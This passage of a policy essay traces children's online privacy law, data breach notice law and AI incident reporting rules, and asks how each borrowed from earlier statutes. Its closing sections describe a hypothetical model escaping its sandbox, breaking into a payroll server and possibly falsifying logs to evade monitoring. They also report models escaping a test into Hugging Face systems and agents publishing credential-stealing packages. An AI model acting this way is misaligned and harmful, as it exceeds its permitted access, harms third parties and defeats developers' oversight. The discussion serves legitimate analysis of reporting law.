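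The distinction between child-directed and general-audience services matters in practice. YouTube told one advertising company that it had no users under 13 and so did not need to comply with COPPA, while Google told the toy maker Mattel that YouTube led television in reaching children aged 6 to 11. In 2019 Google paid $170 million to settle the resulting case, in which the FTC and New York treated individual YouTube channels as services directed to children.

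COPPA's age threshold of 13 was a compromise. Advertising rules had long treated children 12 and under as a separate group because they are easier for marketers to manipulate. The first Senate bill also gave older teenagers some protection by requiring sites to notify their parents. Civil liberties groups objected that a 15-year-old might then avoid looking for information she did not want her parents to know about, and online businesses opposed the higher age for their own reasons. Edward Markey, who sponsored the House bill, told the Wall Street Journal in 2019 that he had wanted 16 and had thought 13 too young even then. Congress thus had a reason to treat young children differently, but it had not established that a 13-year-old could manage her own data.

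The FTC has since updated the rule that implements the act. In 2013 it extended the definition of "personal information" to photos, voice recordings, precise location, and cookies or other identifiers that recognize a device across sites. It also made advertising networks responsible if they knew they were collecting data through a children's site. The 2025 amendments added biometric data such as voiceprints to the definition, prohibited companies from keeping children's data indefinitely, and required separate parental consent for most disclosures to third parties. The FTC said the consent requirement covers disclosures for training AI. Companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the amendments.

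In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, this is layering. But the FTC could not change the age limit or the actual-knowledge standard, because Congress had written both into the statute. Those provisions drifted instead. Their wording stayed the same, but their effect changed as children moved from children's sites to services built for everyone.

### Under-13s on paper

Verifying parental consent costs money, so many general-audience services banned children under 13 instead. Facebook, for example, asked new users for their date of birth and turned away anyone whose answer put them under 13, but a 10-year-old could get in by entering an earlier year.

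Many parents helped their underage children join Facebook. boyd, Hargittai, Schultz and colleagues surveyed a national sample of 1,007 American parents with children aged 10 to 14 in July 2011 for *Why parents help their children lie to Facebook about age* (2011). Of the parents of 12-year-olds, 55% said their child had a Facebook account. Of that group, 82% had known when the child signed up, and 76% had helped create the account. Across the whole sample, 36% of parents said their child had joined before turning 13, and about two-thirds of those parents had helped.

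Some parents misunderstood the limit. Only about half of parents knew that Facebook had a minimum age, and a third of those thought it was just a recommendation. But 78% of parents considered it acceptable for a child to break a minimum-age rule in at least some circumstances. COPPA was supposed to let parents decide, but on Facebook they could do so only by lying about their child's age.

The survey covers one site and relies on what parents remembered and were willing to admit. It also cannot show what Facebook would have done without COPPA, although it's hard to see why so many American services would otherwise have chosen exactly 13 as their minimum age. A false birthday also causes trouble later, because a girl who joins at 10 by claiming to be 13 will have an adult account at 15. The British regulator Ofcom found in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media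 profile had an account registered to an adult's age.

The actual-knowledge standard also gives a company a reason not to look closely at whether its users are children. In a 2023 lawsuit, 33 states alleged that Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of under-13s on Instagram since 2019 and had disabled only a fraction of the accounts. If the allegation is right, Meta did not reliably act even on information it received.

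### What other lawmakers kept

The European Commission's 2012 draft of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required parental consent for children under 13, and the accompanying impact assessment cited COPPA as the inspiration for the rule. Late in the negotiations, in 2015, governments pushed to raise the age to 16. The compromise in Article 8 sets a default of 16 and lets each country go as low as 13. Germany and Ireland kept 16, France chose 15, Italy 14 and Sweden 13.

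California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 bars businesses from selling the data of anyone under 16 without permission. Children aged 13 to 15 can give that permission themselves, but a parent or guardian must give it for younger children. The law thus kept COPPA's age limit of 13 while extending protection to older children.

| Law | Age line | Who can consent | When the company has duties |
|---|---|---|---|
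| COPPA, 1998 | Under 13 | Parent | The service is directed to children, or the company has actual knowledge |
| GDPR Article 8, adopted 2016 | Under 16, or as low as 13 | Parent | The company offers a service directly to a child and relies on consent |
| California privacy act, 2018 | Under 16 | Parent below 13, then the teenager | Actual knowledge, which includes willful disregard of age |
| UK children's code, 2020 | Under 18 | Parent below 13, where consent is needed | Children are likely to use the service |
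| Australian minimum age, 2024 | Under 16 | Nobody | The platform lets people hold accounts |

Article 8 of the GDPR applies only when a company relies on consent as its legal basis for using the data. Companies often rely on a contract or on their "legitimate interests" instead. When Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €345 million in 2023, partly for making children's accounts public by default, it used the GDPR's general rules on fairness and design. The GDPR's much broader rules could therefore deal with some of what the inherited consent rule missed.

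### Regulating the design

The UK children's code, formally the Age Appropriate Design Code, departs further from COPPA. Beeban Kidron, a filmmaker and member of the House of Lords, led the campaign to put it into the Data Protection Act 2018, and companies had to conform by September 2021. Its 15 standards include putting children's interests first, switching off location tracking by default and not nudging children to give up their privacy. The code applies even to a service that bans children in its terms, if they are likely to use it anyway.

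In the months before the deadline, Instagram made new teenage accounts private by default, YouTube turned off autoplay for users under 18, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late at night. These changes closely match the code. The companies were also under pressure in the United States, so the code may not be the only cause, but COPPA had produced nothing similar for teenagers in two decades.

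California adopted its own version of the British code in 2022. The legislature referred businesses to the original for guidance, and Kidron's organization, 5Rights, co-sponsored the bill. The act required companies to assess how their products might harm children before launching them, and to either estimate users' ages or give everyone a child's level of privacy.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued before the act took effect, and federal judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked it in September 2023. In August 2024 an appeals court agreed that the required assessments likely violated the First Amendment, because they made companies form opinions about which content might harm children and then reduce children's exposure to it. The court sent the rest of the act back for closer analysis, and Freeman blocked the whole act again in March 2025. California appealed.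 Maryland, Vermont and Nebraska have since passed design codes with wording meant to focus less on content.

Britain and California started with much the same text but got very different results, because the US Constitution makes it easier to regulate what a company does with data than how it presents speech. The habits COPPA created can't explain the difference, since California's legislators willingly abandoned them.

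### Sixteen in Australia

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for platforms that fail to do so. Parents cannot waive the age limit. Platforms cannot rely solely on the birthday a user enters or accept only government identity documents as proof of age.

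Australia's law is strong evidence against lock-in in the general sense, because it shows that a country can depart from COPPA's approach. American companies had applied the American age limit in Australia for years, but their sign-up systems did not stop Parliament from replacing the age, the parental choice and the knowledge standard in a single act. Whether the new rules work better is a separate question. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026, according to Australia's online safety regulator. Australia has only about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so many of these accounts were presumably duplicates or disused, and the figure does not measure how many teenagers returned with a false date of birth.

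Lock-in is harder to show in the United States. In 2011, the year of the Facebook survey, Markey and the Republican Joe Barton introduced a bill to extend privacy protection to teenagers up to 17, so Congress had an alternative for fifteen years. But to call the delay lock-in, one would have to show that COPPA itself created the resistance. Disputes over state law, private lawsuits and free speech have also blocked other privacy bills, including ones unrelated to children, and they explain the delay at least as well.

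### Companion chatbots

AI companions are chatbots that play a continuing character, such as a friend or a romantic partner. COPPA would limit the personal information a companion may collect from an 11-year-old, but the main danger is what the chatbot tells her and how attached she becomes to it. Sewell Setzer, a Florida boy who killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, was 14 and too old for COPPA to protect.

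California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, was one of the first laws on companion chatbots. To run one for users of any age, a company must have a procedure for preventing it from encouraging suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

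SB 243 therefore combines the two approaches. Its suicide procedure regulates the product. Its extra duties depend on the user's age and the company's knowledge of it, as under COPPA, but no parent has to consent. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on the same day. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Children's access would have depended on the chatbot's design, and Newsom feared the bill would amount to a ban for minors.

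The three-hour interval for reminders also appears in an earlier New York law on AI companions and in the bill that the House of Representatives passed in June 2026. Three hours is arbitrary enough that the drafters very probably copied it.

### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google in October 2024, a year before California passed its law. She relied on product liability, the ordinary law on dangerous goods. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) summarizes her argument that technology companies should be strictly liable when they fail to prevent harm to minors from foreseeable use. Under strict liability, she would not have to prove carelessness. Such a claim also does not involve consent or actual knowledge, the two conditions that matter most under COPPA.

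In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product as far as its design was concerned, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's CNN report, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. That gave the families a result sooner but left Conway's view as a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects long litigation over the open questions. Families have brought similar claims against OpenAI. Kentucky sued Character.AI the day after news of the settlements, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first such case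 by a state.

Character.AI responded in October 2025 by announcing that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. The company cited questions from regulators, according to Fortune (2025), and the FTC was examining seven chatbot companies at the time. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the change might also protect the company from further legal action. A lawsuit about a dangerous design thus had much the same effect as COPPA had on Facebook. In both cases, the company found it simpler to exclude minors than to make the product suitable for them. Character.AI did, however, plan to check ages instead of relying only on a typed birthday.

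Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company acknowledged the burden of its legal costs in court filings but said the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

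Character.ai's bankruptcy brought the case back to COPPA's original subject, children's data, because the assets the company needed to sell included years of intimate conversations. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for how a buyer should handle user data, but the standard contract for bidders contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). In early December, Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney won a $20 million license to some of the technology. The sale still needs the court's approval. The chief executive, Colin Adams, described the new owner as committed to upholding the platform's safety standards (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

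### Two versions in Congress

On June 29, 2026, the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117. It combines more than a dozen bills on privacy, social media, games and chatbots. Five weeks later, on August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a rival set, including its own Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and two bills on chatbots. Their main provisions rest on different mixtures of the COPPA model and design rules:

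| Measure | Age, consent and knowledge | Design of the product |
|---|---|---|
| House: COPPA 2.0 | Parental consent below 14; separate rights for ages 14 to 17; "should have known" standard | Mostly limits on data and personalized advertising |
| House: chatbot rules | Same knowledge standard; no parental consent | AI disclosure, crisis resources, a prompt to take a break after three hours |
| House: KOSA | Same knowledge standard | Protective default settings and policies on listed harms, but no duty of care |
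| Senate: KOSA | Protects minors only | Duty of reasonable care in design, as well as protective defaults |
| Senate: CHATBOT Act | Verifiable parental consent and family accounts | Protective defaults; reasonable efforts against obscene material and the encouragement of suicide |
| Senate: Youth AI Privacy Act | Protects minors only | No advertising; limits on memory and manipulative features |

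The House bill would raise COPPA's age limit by only one year, but it would change the knowledge standard much more. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that a company "should have known" a user's age if a reasonably diligent company would have found out. Ignoring signs of a user's age would no longer protect a company. The law firm Pillsbury expects regulators to look at evidence such as a product's design, marketing and audience. Other parts of the package use a weaker test, which would require authorities to prove that a company suspected the truth and deliberately avoided learning it.

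Critics think the stronger test will lead to age checks for everybody. The House text does not generally require them, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) quotes Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who argues that services will be afraid to trust their users and will turn to identity documents and face scans. This seems right for services with many teenagers. The actual-knowledge standard led to false birthdays because companies had no reason to check them, and if a new rule gives them a reason, adults will lose some privacy too. The Supreme Court has accepted that loss for pornography sites, but some lower courts have rejected it for ordinary platforms.

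The two chambers disagree most about the duty of care. The Senate's KOSA would require platforms to take reasonable care, when creating design features, to prevent certain harms to minors, including eating disorders and depression. The House bill would require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" on a list of harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, and specifies that this does not create a duty of care. If a feed kept showing diet videos to a 14-year-old, the FTC could ask under the Senate bill whether a careful company would have built the feed that way. Under the House bill, it would mostly ask whether the company had adequate policies on the listed harms and followed them.

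Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, told a briefing before the House vote that the bill would shield companies from lawsuits over products they knew were harmful. She probably overstates the risk, since the bill expressly preserves state product liability law, the basis of Garcia's case, and lets states pass stricter rules. The opposite objection to the Senate version is more serious. In *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026), David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a duty of care would let the government treat lawful speech as dangerous to minors. A similar objection stopped California's design code. The Senate version refers to design features instead of content, but it is hard to judge whether a recommendation feed causes depression without considering what it recommends.

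The Senate's approach to chatbots is closer than the House's to COPPA, the 1998 law, in its use of verifiable parental consent. LaCasse reports in *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills* that the CHATBOT Act would require AI companies to offer family accounts and obtain this consent before minors use the service. The bill takes the phrase from COPPA and extends the idea to teenagers. The House removed a requirement for verifiable consent from its safeguards and parental tools shortly before the vote. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects that the Senate bill prescribes a single way of supervising teenagers. Consent also does little to make a chatbot safer once a parent has given it. That protection has to come from the bill's default settings and suicide provisions, which would be just as useful without the consent requirement.

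The Youth AI Privacy Act addresses the particular danger of companion chatbots more directly. Markey, now a senator, wanted to stop a chatbot from drawing on a minor's conversations after 30 days, because a long memory lets it personalize its replies and can deepen a child's attachment. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, answered that parents should be able to choose a longer period, since memory makes chatbots more useful for tasks such as language learning. His amendment to remove the cap passed 15 to 13 on party lines, so a rule about how the product works became, in part, another decision for parents. The committee also removed injured people's right to sue, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

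Neither package appears to have had a Senate floor vote by early December 2026. A separate bill would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue platforms. Its supporters have got it into an amendment to the annual defense bill, Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. The KIDS Act and the Senate committee's bills will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers agree on a text first.

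## Data breach notices, from California's 2002 law to AI incident reports

When Congress passed COPPA, which limits what companies may collect from children, no state had a general rule requiring companies to tell people their data had been stolen. California introduced one in 2002, after an intruder broke into the state government's payroll records, and every other state eventually followed. Europe developed a different system, in which companies report first to a public authority. Incident reporting under the new AI laws resembles the European system more than California's.

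### The payroll break-in

On April 5, 2002, an intruder got into a server at the Stephen P. Teale Data Center that held payroll data, including Social Security numbers, on about 265,000 California state employees. A thief can use a Social Security number to open a credit card account in someone else's name. One of the numbers belonged to Governor Gray Davis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyber Crime Fighters Escape Funding Cut*. Staff discovered the intrusion on May 7, but the state did not tell its employees until late May.

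The second delay was deliberate. The state controller's office told a computer crime task force on the day of the discovery, and the task force advised against telling the employees because publicity would hamper its investigation, according to the Associated Press' *Hearing set on hacked state computers; employee groups complain* (2002). Skinner (2003), in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*, adds that the server was outside the data center's firewall, and that technicians had installed a necessary security patch on the other payroll server but not this one. The center's director told a state Senate subcommittee that nobody would ever be completely sure whether the intruder had taken anything.

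State senator Steve Peace, whose committee on privacy was investigating the delay, reworked his pending bill, SB 1386, to deal with such cases. Joe Simitian carried a companion bill in the lower house. A draft of *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, quotes Simitian's later explanation of how the law came about, which included "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures". Pierson expects this kind of luck to matter most at the start of a path. Davis signed the bill in September 2002, and it took effect on July 1, 2003.

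### What SB 1386 required

Suppose a hacker copies the customer file of an online shoe shop. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), the shop has to check what the file contained. The law covers a person's name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's license or state identity card number, or a financial account number with any code needed to use it. It does not cover a list of names and shoe sizes, or a file in which the shop had encrypted both the names and the numbers.

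California's 2002 law applies to any company that does business in California, wherever it is based. A company that reasonably believes an outsider has made an "unauthorized acquisition" of personal data must tell every affected Californian "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", normally by letter or electronic notice. If that would cost more than $250,000 or the breach affects more than 500,000 people, the company can instead send emails, post a conspicuous notice on its website and inform the major statewide media. Customers can sue if a violation injures them.

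California's original 2002 law required a company to warn customers about a breach so that they could cancel a card or watch their accounts. It did not require the company to tell any public authority, and injured customers were its main enforcers.

Business groups wanted companies to owe notice only if they had proof that someone had taken the data. The Investment Company Institute, which represents mutual funds, warned that a looser standard would alarm people unnecessarily, but legislators refused to change the bill. As Skinner explains, the only real proof is often a case of identity theft, so a company could have waited until someone had suffered the harm the notice was supposed to prevent.

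The law had other weaknesses. It did not define encryption, so a company might have claimed the exception for data that was easy to decrypt. California added a definition in 2015 through AB 964 (LegiScan, *CA AB964*). SB 1386 also did not cover theft of paper records. It let a company postpone notice if the police thought it would impede an investigation, so the state employees might have waited just as long if the law had already been in force.

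A subtler problem was that the statute did not require companies to look for intrusions. A company that did not monitor its systems might never form a reasonable belief that a breach had occurred. Skinner thought courts might impose a duty to monitor under ordinary contract or negligence law, and that good logs could also save a company money by showing that an intruder had never reached the customer data.

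### ChoicePoint and the other forty-nine states

For almost two years California was the only state with a data breach notice law. In February 2005, ChoicePoint, a company near Atlanta that sold personal information for background checks, announced that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had obtained data from it. It first notified only Californians, as their law required. After officials elsewhere protested, it agreed to notify everyone affected, according to TeachPrivacy, a blog by the privacy scholar Daniel Solove. The number of people affected eventually exceeded 163,000. ChoicePoint paid $10 million in penalties and $5 million toward compensation in a settlement with the FTC.

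According to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, the company used California's law as its guide for the nationwide notices, and Washington then passed a similar law, which took effect that July. By Romanosky and colleagues' count, laws took effect in eight states in 2005 and in another nineteen in 2006. Alabama became the last of the fifty states to enact one in March 2018, a week after South Dakota, according to the National Law Review's *Data Breach Notification Laws Now Enacted in All 50 States* (2018).

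The wording of the state laws shows that legislators copied much of it from California. SB 1386 defines a breach as an "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data" that undermines the "security, confidentiality, or integrity" of personal information, and other states' laws generally repeat those phrases. These dates alone do not show copying, because the ChoicePoint scandal had just made news nationwide and probably explains when the states acted. Romanosky and colleagues checked whether states with more identity theft acted sooner, and found no such pattern.

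At least twenty-five states followed California in requiring notice whenever a company could reasonably assume that an outsider had acquired the data, while others required it only if harm to consumers seemed likely. Companies had failed to get a narrower requirement in California, but they got something close to it elsewhere.

### Europe and the turn toward authorities

The EU first applied breach notice rules to telephone and internet providers. A 2009 amendment to its e-privacy directive required them to report personal data breaches to a national authority, and to tell customers if a breach was likely to adversely affect them. A 2013 regulation required providers to report to the authority within 24 hours, where feasible.

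The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) extended this approach to nearly every organization in 2018. Under Article 33, an organization must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. It must tell the affected people only if the risk to them is high. The European Commission had originally proposed a 24-hour limit. In November 2025, it proposed extending the 72-hour limit to 96 hours and requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches.

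Europeans knew about the American laws. In 2007 a British parliamentary committee called for a breach notification law, one of several foreign endorsements that Romanosky and colleagues mention. But the EU took little of SB 1386's text. The 2009 telecoms directive defines a breach as a security failure that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, and the GDPR repeats that definition almost word for word. The GDPR's documented source is therefore the telecoms directive, with the American statutes as a background example.

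The next rules focused even less on individual victims. NIS2, a 2022 EU directive on the security of important services such as energy and hospitals, requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. It covers incidents that could cause severe disruption as well as those that already have, even if no personal data leaks. A US law of the same year, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Congress left the details to a federal cybersecurity agency. These reports are meant to let the government help the affected company and warn others who might be next.

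American states later required companies to notify authorities as well as the people affected. Since January 2012, a company that notifies more than 500 Californians of a breach has had to send the attorney general a copy of the notice. Senator Joe Simitian wrote that amendment too, and his office justified it partly by saying that law enforcement needed to see "the big picture". In the same announcement, his office cited a survey in which 28% of people who had received a breach letter did not understand the potential consequences.

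Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2026), a consumer group, found that 36 states now require companies to report breaches to the attorney general or another agency, but only 21 publish the reports in a searchable form. States have also replaced flexible wording with fixed deadlines. Alabama gave companies 45 days and South Dakota 60, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. In 2025 California enacted a 30-day limit for notifying consumers. Before the law passed, another law firm, Fisher Phillips, warned that companies might send incomplete notices because an investigation can easily take longer than 30 days.

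Regulators enforce these deadlines. Pillsbury reports that New York's financial regulator imposed a $2 million fine in August 2025 for several failings, including missing a 72-hour deadline.

### What the notices achieved

The evidence on breach notification laws is better than on most technology laws, because states adopted them at different times and the FTC collects identity theft complaints from every state. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared states before and after their laws took effect, using data from 2002 to 2009. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

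Their method controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide trends, and local conditions such as income and unemployment. The main difficulty was that FTC complaints do not separate thefts caused by breaches from those with other causes, such as a stolen wallet, so Romanosky and colleagues had to assume that the laws did not affect the other causes. Victims also report only some thefts, and a breach letter might prompt more people to complain, which would make a law look less effective than it was.

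*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) examines which provisions of the laws affected identity theft reports. For each state, Kesari combined data from states that lacked the provision to build a "synthetic" counterpart whose reports had followed a similar course before the law changed. The estimated effect is the gap that opened between the state and its counterpart after the change.

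| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify affected people | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit | −9.3% |
| Right of consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| Notice for encrypted data if the thief can unlock it | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

Kesari concludes that it helps to inform organizations with more expertise than the average consumer, though he cannot say exactly how they reduce theft. The last row suggests that more notices are not always better. One explanation is that people stop paying attention when they receive too many. Another is that more notices lead to more complaints without more crime, but Kesari finds little support for that. He also warns that twenty years of annual data is a short series for this method, so small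 differences between the rows mean little.

In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Greenwood and Vaaler (2023) found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states adopted the laws, and no decrease in misuse of the data over the longer term. The first result is hard to interpret, because a law that forces companies to disclose breaches will raise the recorded number even if the true number falls. The misuse result is less affected by this problem, and it conflicts with the two estimates above.

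There is also doubt about whether the fear of losing customers after disclosing a breach leads companies to improve their security. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, examined 302 stores of an American retailer over the 20 weeks around its announcement of a large breach and found no loss of revenue. The study covered only one retailer, whose customers may have had few convenient alternatives. If its result and that of the 2011 study, which Telang also worked on, are both right, the benefit of disclosure may come mainly from people protecting themselves after a warning.

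Breach notices can help people prevent misuse of their data only if some time passes between its theft and its use. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) examined 19 breaches that each exposed at least 10 million records. Identity theft reports rose for a limited period afterwards, and there was no comparable rise in a placebo test on periods without such a breach. Many people therefore have a chance to act on a prompt letter, although the rise also shows that the letters don't stop all the damage.

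Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *Breached!* (2022) that breach notification comes too late. In their view, data security law concentrates on the breached organization, does too little to prevent breaches, and largely ignores others who contributed, such as the makers of insecure software. They are right about prevention, since a letter cannot recover a stolen Social Security number. Their objection is weaker against the original purpose of SB 1386, which was to warn people before a thief used the number. Such a warning is much less useful when the incident itself is the catastrophe, because the harm has already happened.

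### Deadlines for AI incidents

Four sets of rules now require the companies that build the most capable AI models to report serious incidents to an authority. Three are state laws that also regulate how developers manage severe risks: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The fourth is the EU's AI Act, which says only that companies must report "without undue delay". Its Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the act, sets the deadlines. The table draws on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

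| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury; harm on a catastrophic scale; deception of the developer that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, with the same scale for a catastrophe as SB 53 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
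| Illinois SB 315 | Safety incidents, with the same scale for a catastrophe as SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | Death of a person | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Under the three state laws, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

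New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents is the one that most resembles breach law. The same deadline appeared in SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. CSIS notes that rules on data breaches and attacks on critical infrastructure sometimes use it too. Under SB 1047, the 72 hours would have run from when a developer had a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, and the critical infrastructure act has nearly the same wording. These similarities make borrowing plausible, but "reasonable belief" is a common legal phrase, and no drafter appears to have named a breach or cybersecurity law as the source.

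The European deadlines come from medical device law rather than breach law, and their origin is better documented. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices gives manufacturers 2, 10 or 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity, with 10 days for a death. The AI Act repeats those three periods for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. The Code of Practice applies them to the most capable models and adds a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

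Some of the other similarities probably arose because the same people were involved. CSIS notes that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. It also notes that many of the same companies and campaign groups commented on both the American bills and the European code. CSIS describes the result as parallel development, rather than one jurisdiction simply exporting its model to the others.

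### How the laws treat a near miss

SB 1386 requires notice when data is exposed, whether or not a thief ever uses it, while SB 53 mostly requires a report only after an injury. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization that has proposed changes to SB 53, points out that a foreign government's theft of a model's weights would often not be reportable unless somebody got hurt. California's AI law is thus less precautionary than its breach law was two decades earlier. SB 53 cannot have inherited this weakness from SB 1386, whose drafters had rejected a requirement to wait for harm.

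The medical device regulation defines a serious incident as one that "led, might have led or might lead" to serious harm. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used nearly the same words, so it covered near misses. Here too, legislators chose a narrower text, and under the final act an incident must lead to harm, directly or indirectly.

They had some reason for caution, because almost any software failure might have led to something worse, and an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss the important one. Kesari's figure for low-risk breaches suggests that over-reporting can do damage. But those notices went to consumers, who can do little with a vague warning. A specialized agency can compare reports and ask questions, and there are far fewer frontier developers than companies with customer databases.

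An invented case shows how much depends on the definition. A large developer sells its most capable model in California and the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. One night, during an internal programming task, the model escapes its restricted environment, breaks into a payroll company's server, and copies the names and Social Security numbers of 40,000 Californians. An engineer shuts it down the next morning. Nobody is hurt, and the repairs cost $2 million.

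Under SB 53 the developer would probably not have to report this. Nobody stole the model's weights. The developer lost control of the model, but this caused no death or injury, and $2 million is far too little to count as a catastrophe. The only other ground for reporting is deception. If the model falsified its logs to evade the developer's monitoring, the developer would have to decide whether the behavior "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and it would not have to report if it honestly concluded that the behavior did not.

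In the EU the developer would probably have five days to report. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" fits poorly, because it was written for finished AI products and "serious harm to property" seems to cover only physical objects. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice fill the gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches. The institute argues that this covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court or settles what makes a breach "serious". If the developer had used the model only internally and never put it on the European market, the duty might not apply.

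By contrast, the law that grew out of the 2002 break-in clearly requires the payroll company to warn 40,000 people within 30 days and send a copy of the notice to California's attorney general. The company could tell them what the intruder took, but only the developer could explain why a model had left its test environment and whether it might do so again.

Whether the same escape had to be reported would depend largely on where the model happened to go. If the payroll company's firewall had stopped it, neither California's 2002 law nor SB 53 would require a report, and it is unclear whether the European rules cover such near misses. If the model had instead entered a hospital's system and the disruption had injured a patient, SB 53 would require a report within 15 days.

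This gap has now appeared in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI told the European authorities about it, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, it did not report an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded a public software registry with packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

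Even when SB 53 requires a report, the developer must give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a short description. The law does not authorize the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. The office also cannot pass a report to other developers that may have the same flaw. The public gets only a yearly summary with combined figures.

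A California executive order has since directed state officials to recommend a new definition of the incidents developers must report, one that includes loss of control of the kind OpenAI experienced. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that developers report the theft of model weights, a model's escape from the developer's controls or an autonomous cyberattack as soon as it occurs, whether or not it causes harm. Developers would also report near misses that they consider important for public safety. Under the proposal, the state could compel records and testimony and send confidential warnings to other companies.

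A broader reporting duty would give developers more reason not to look too closely at what their models do, much as SB 1386, California's 2002 breach law, gave companies a reason not to monitor their servers. The institute therefore wants developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which SB 1386 did not require.

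## Publishing one's own rules, from privacy policies to frontier safety frameworks

Besides requiring reports after something goes wrong, the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, and to follow it. Each company writes its own rules, and the state can punish it for breaking them. American privacy law has worked in much the same way since the late 1990s.

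### Privacy policies as promises

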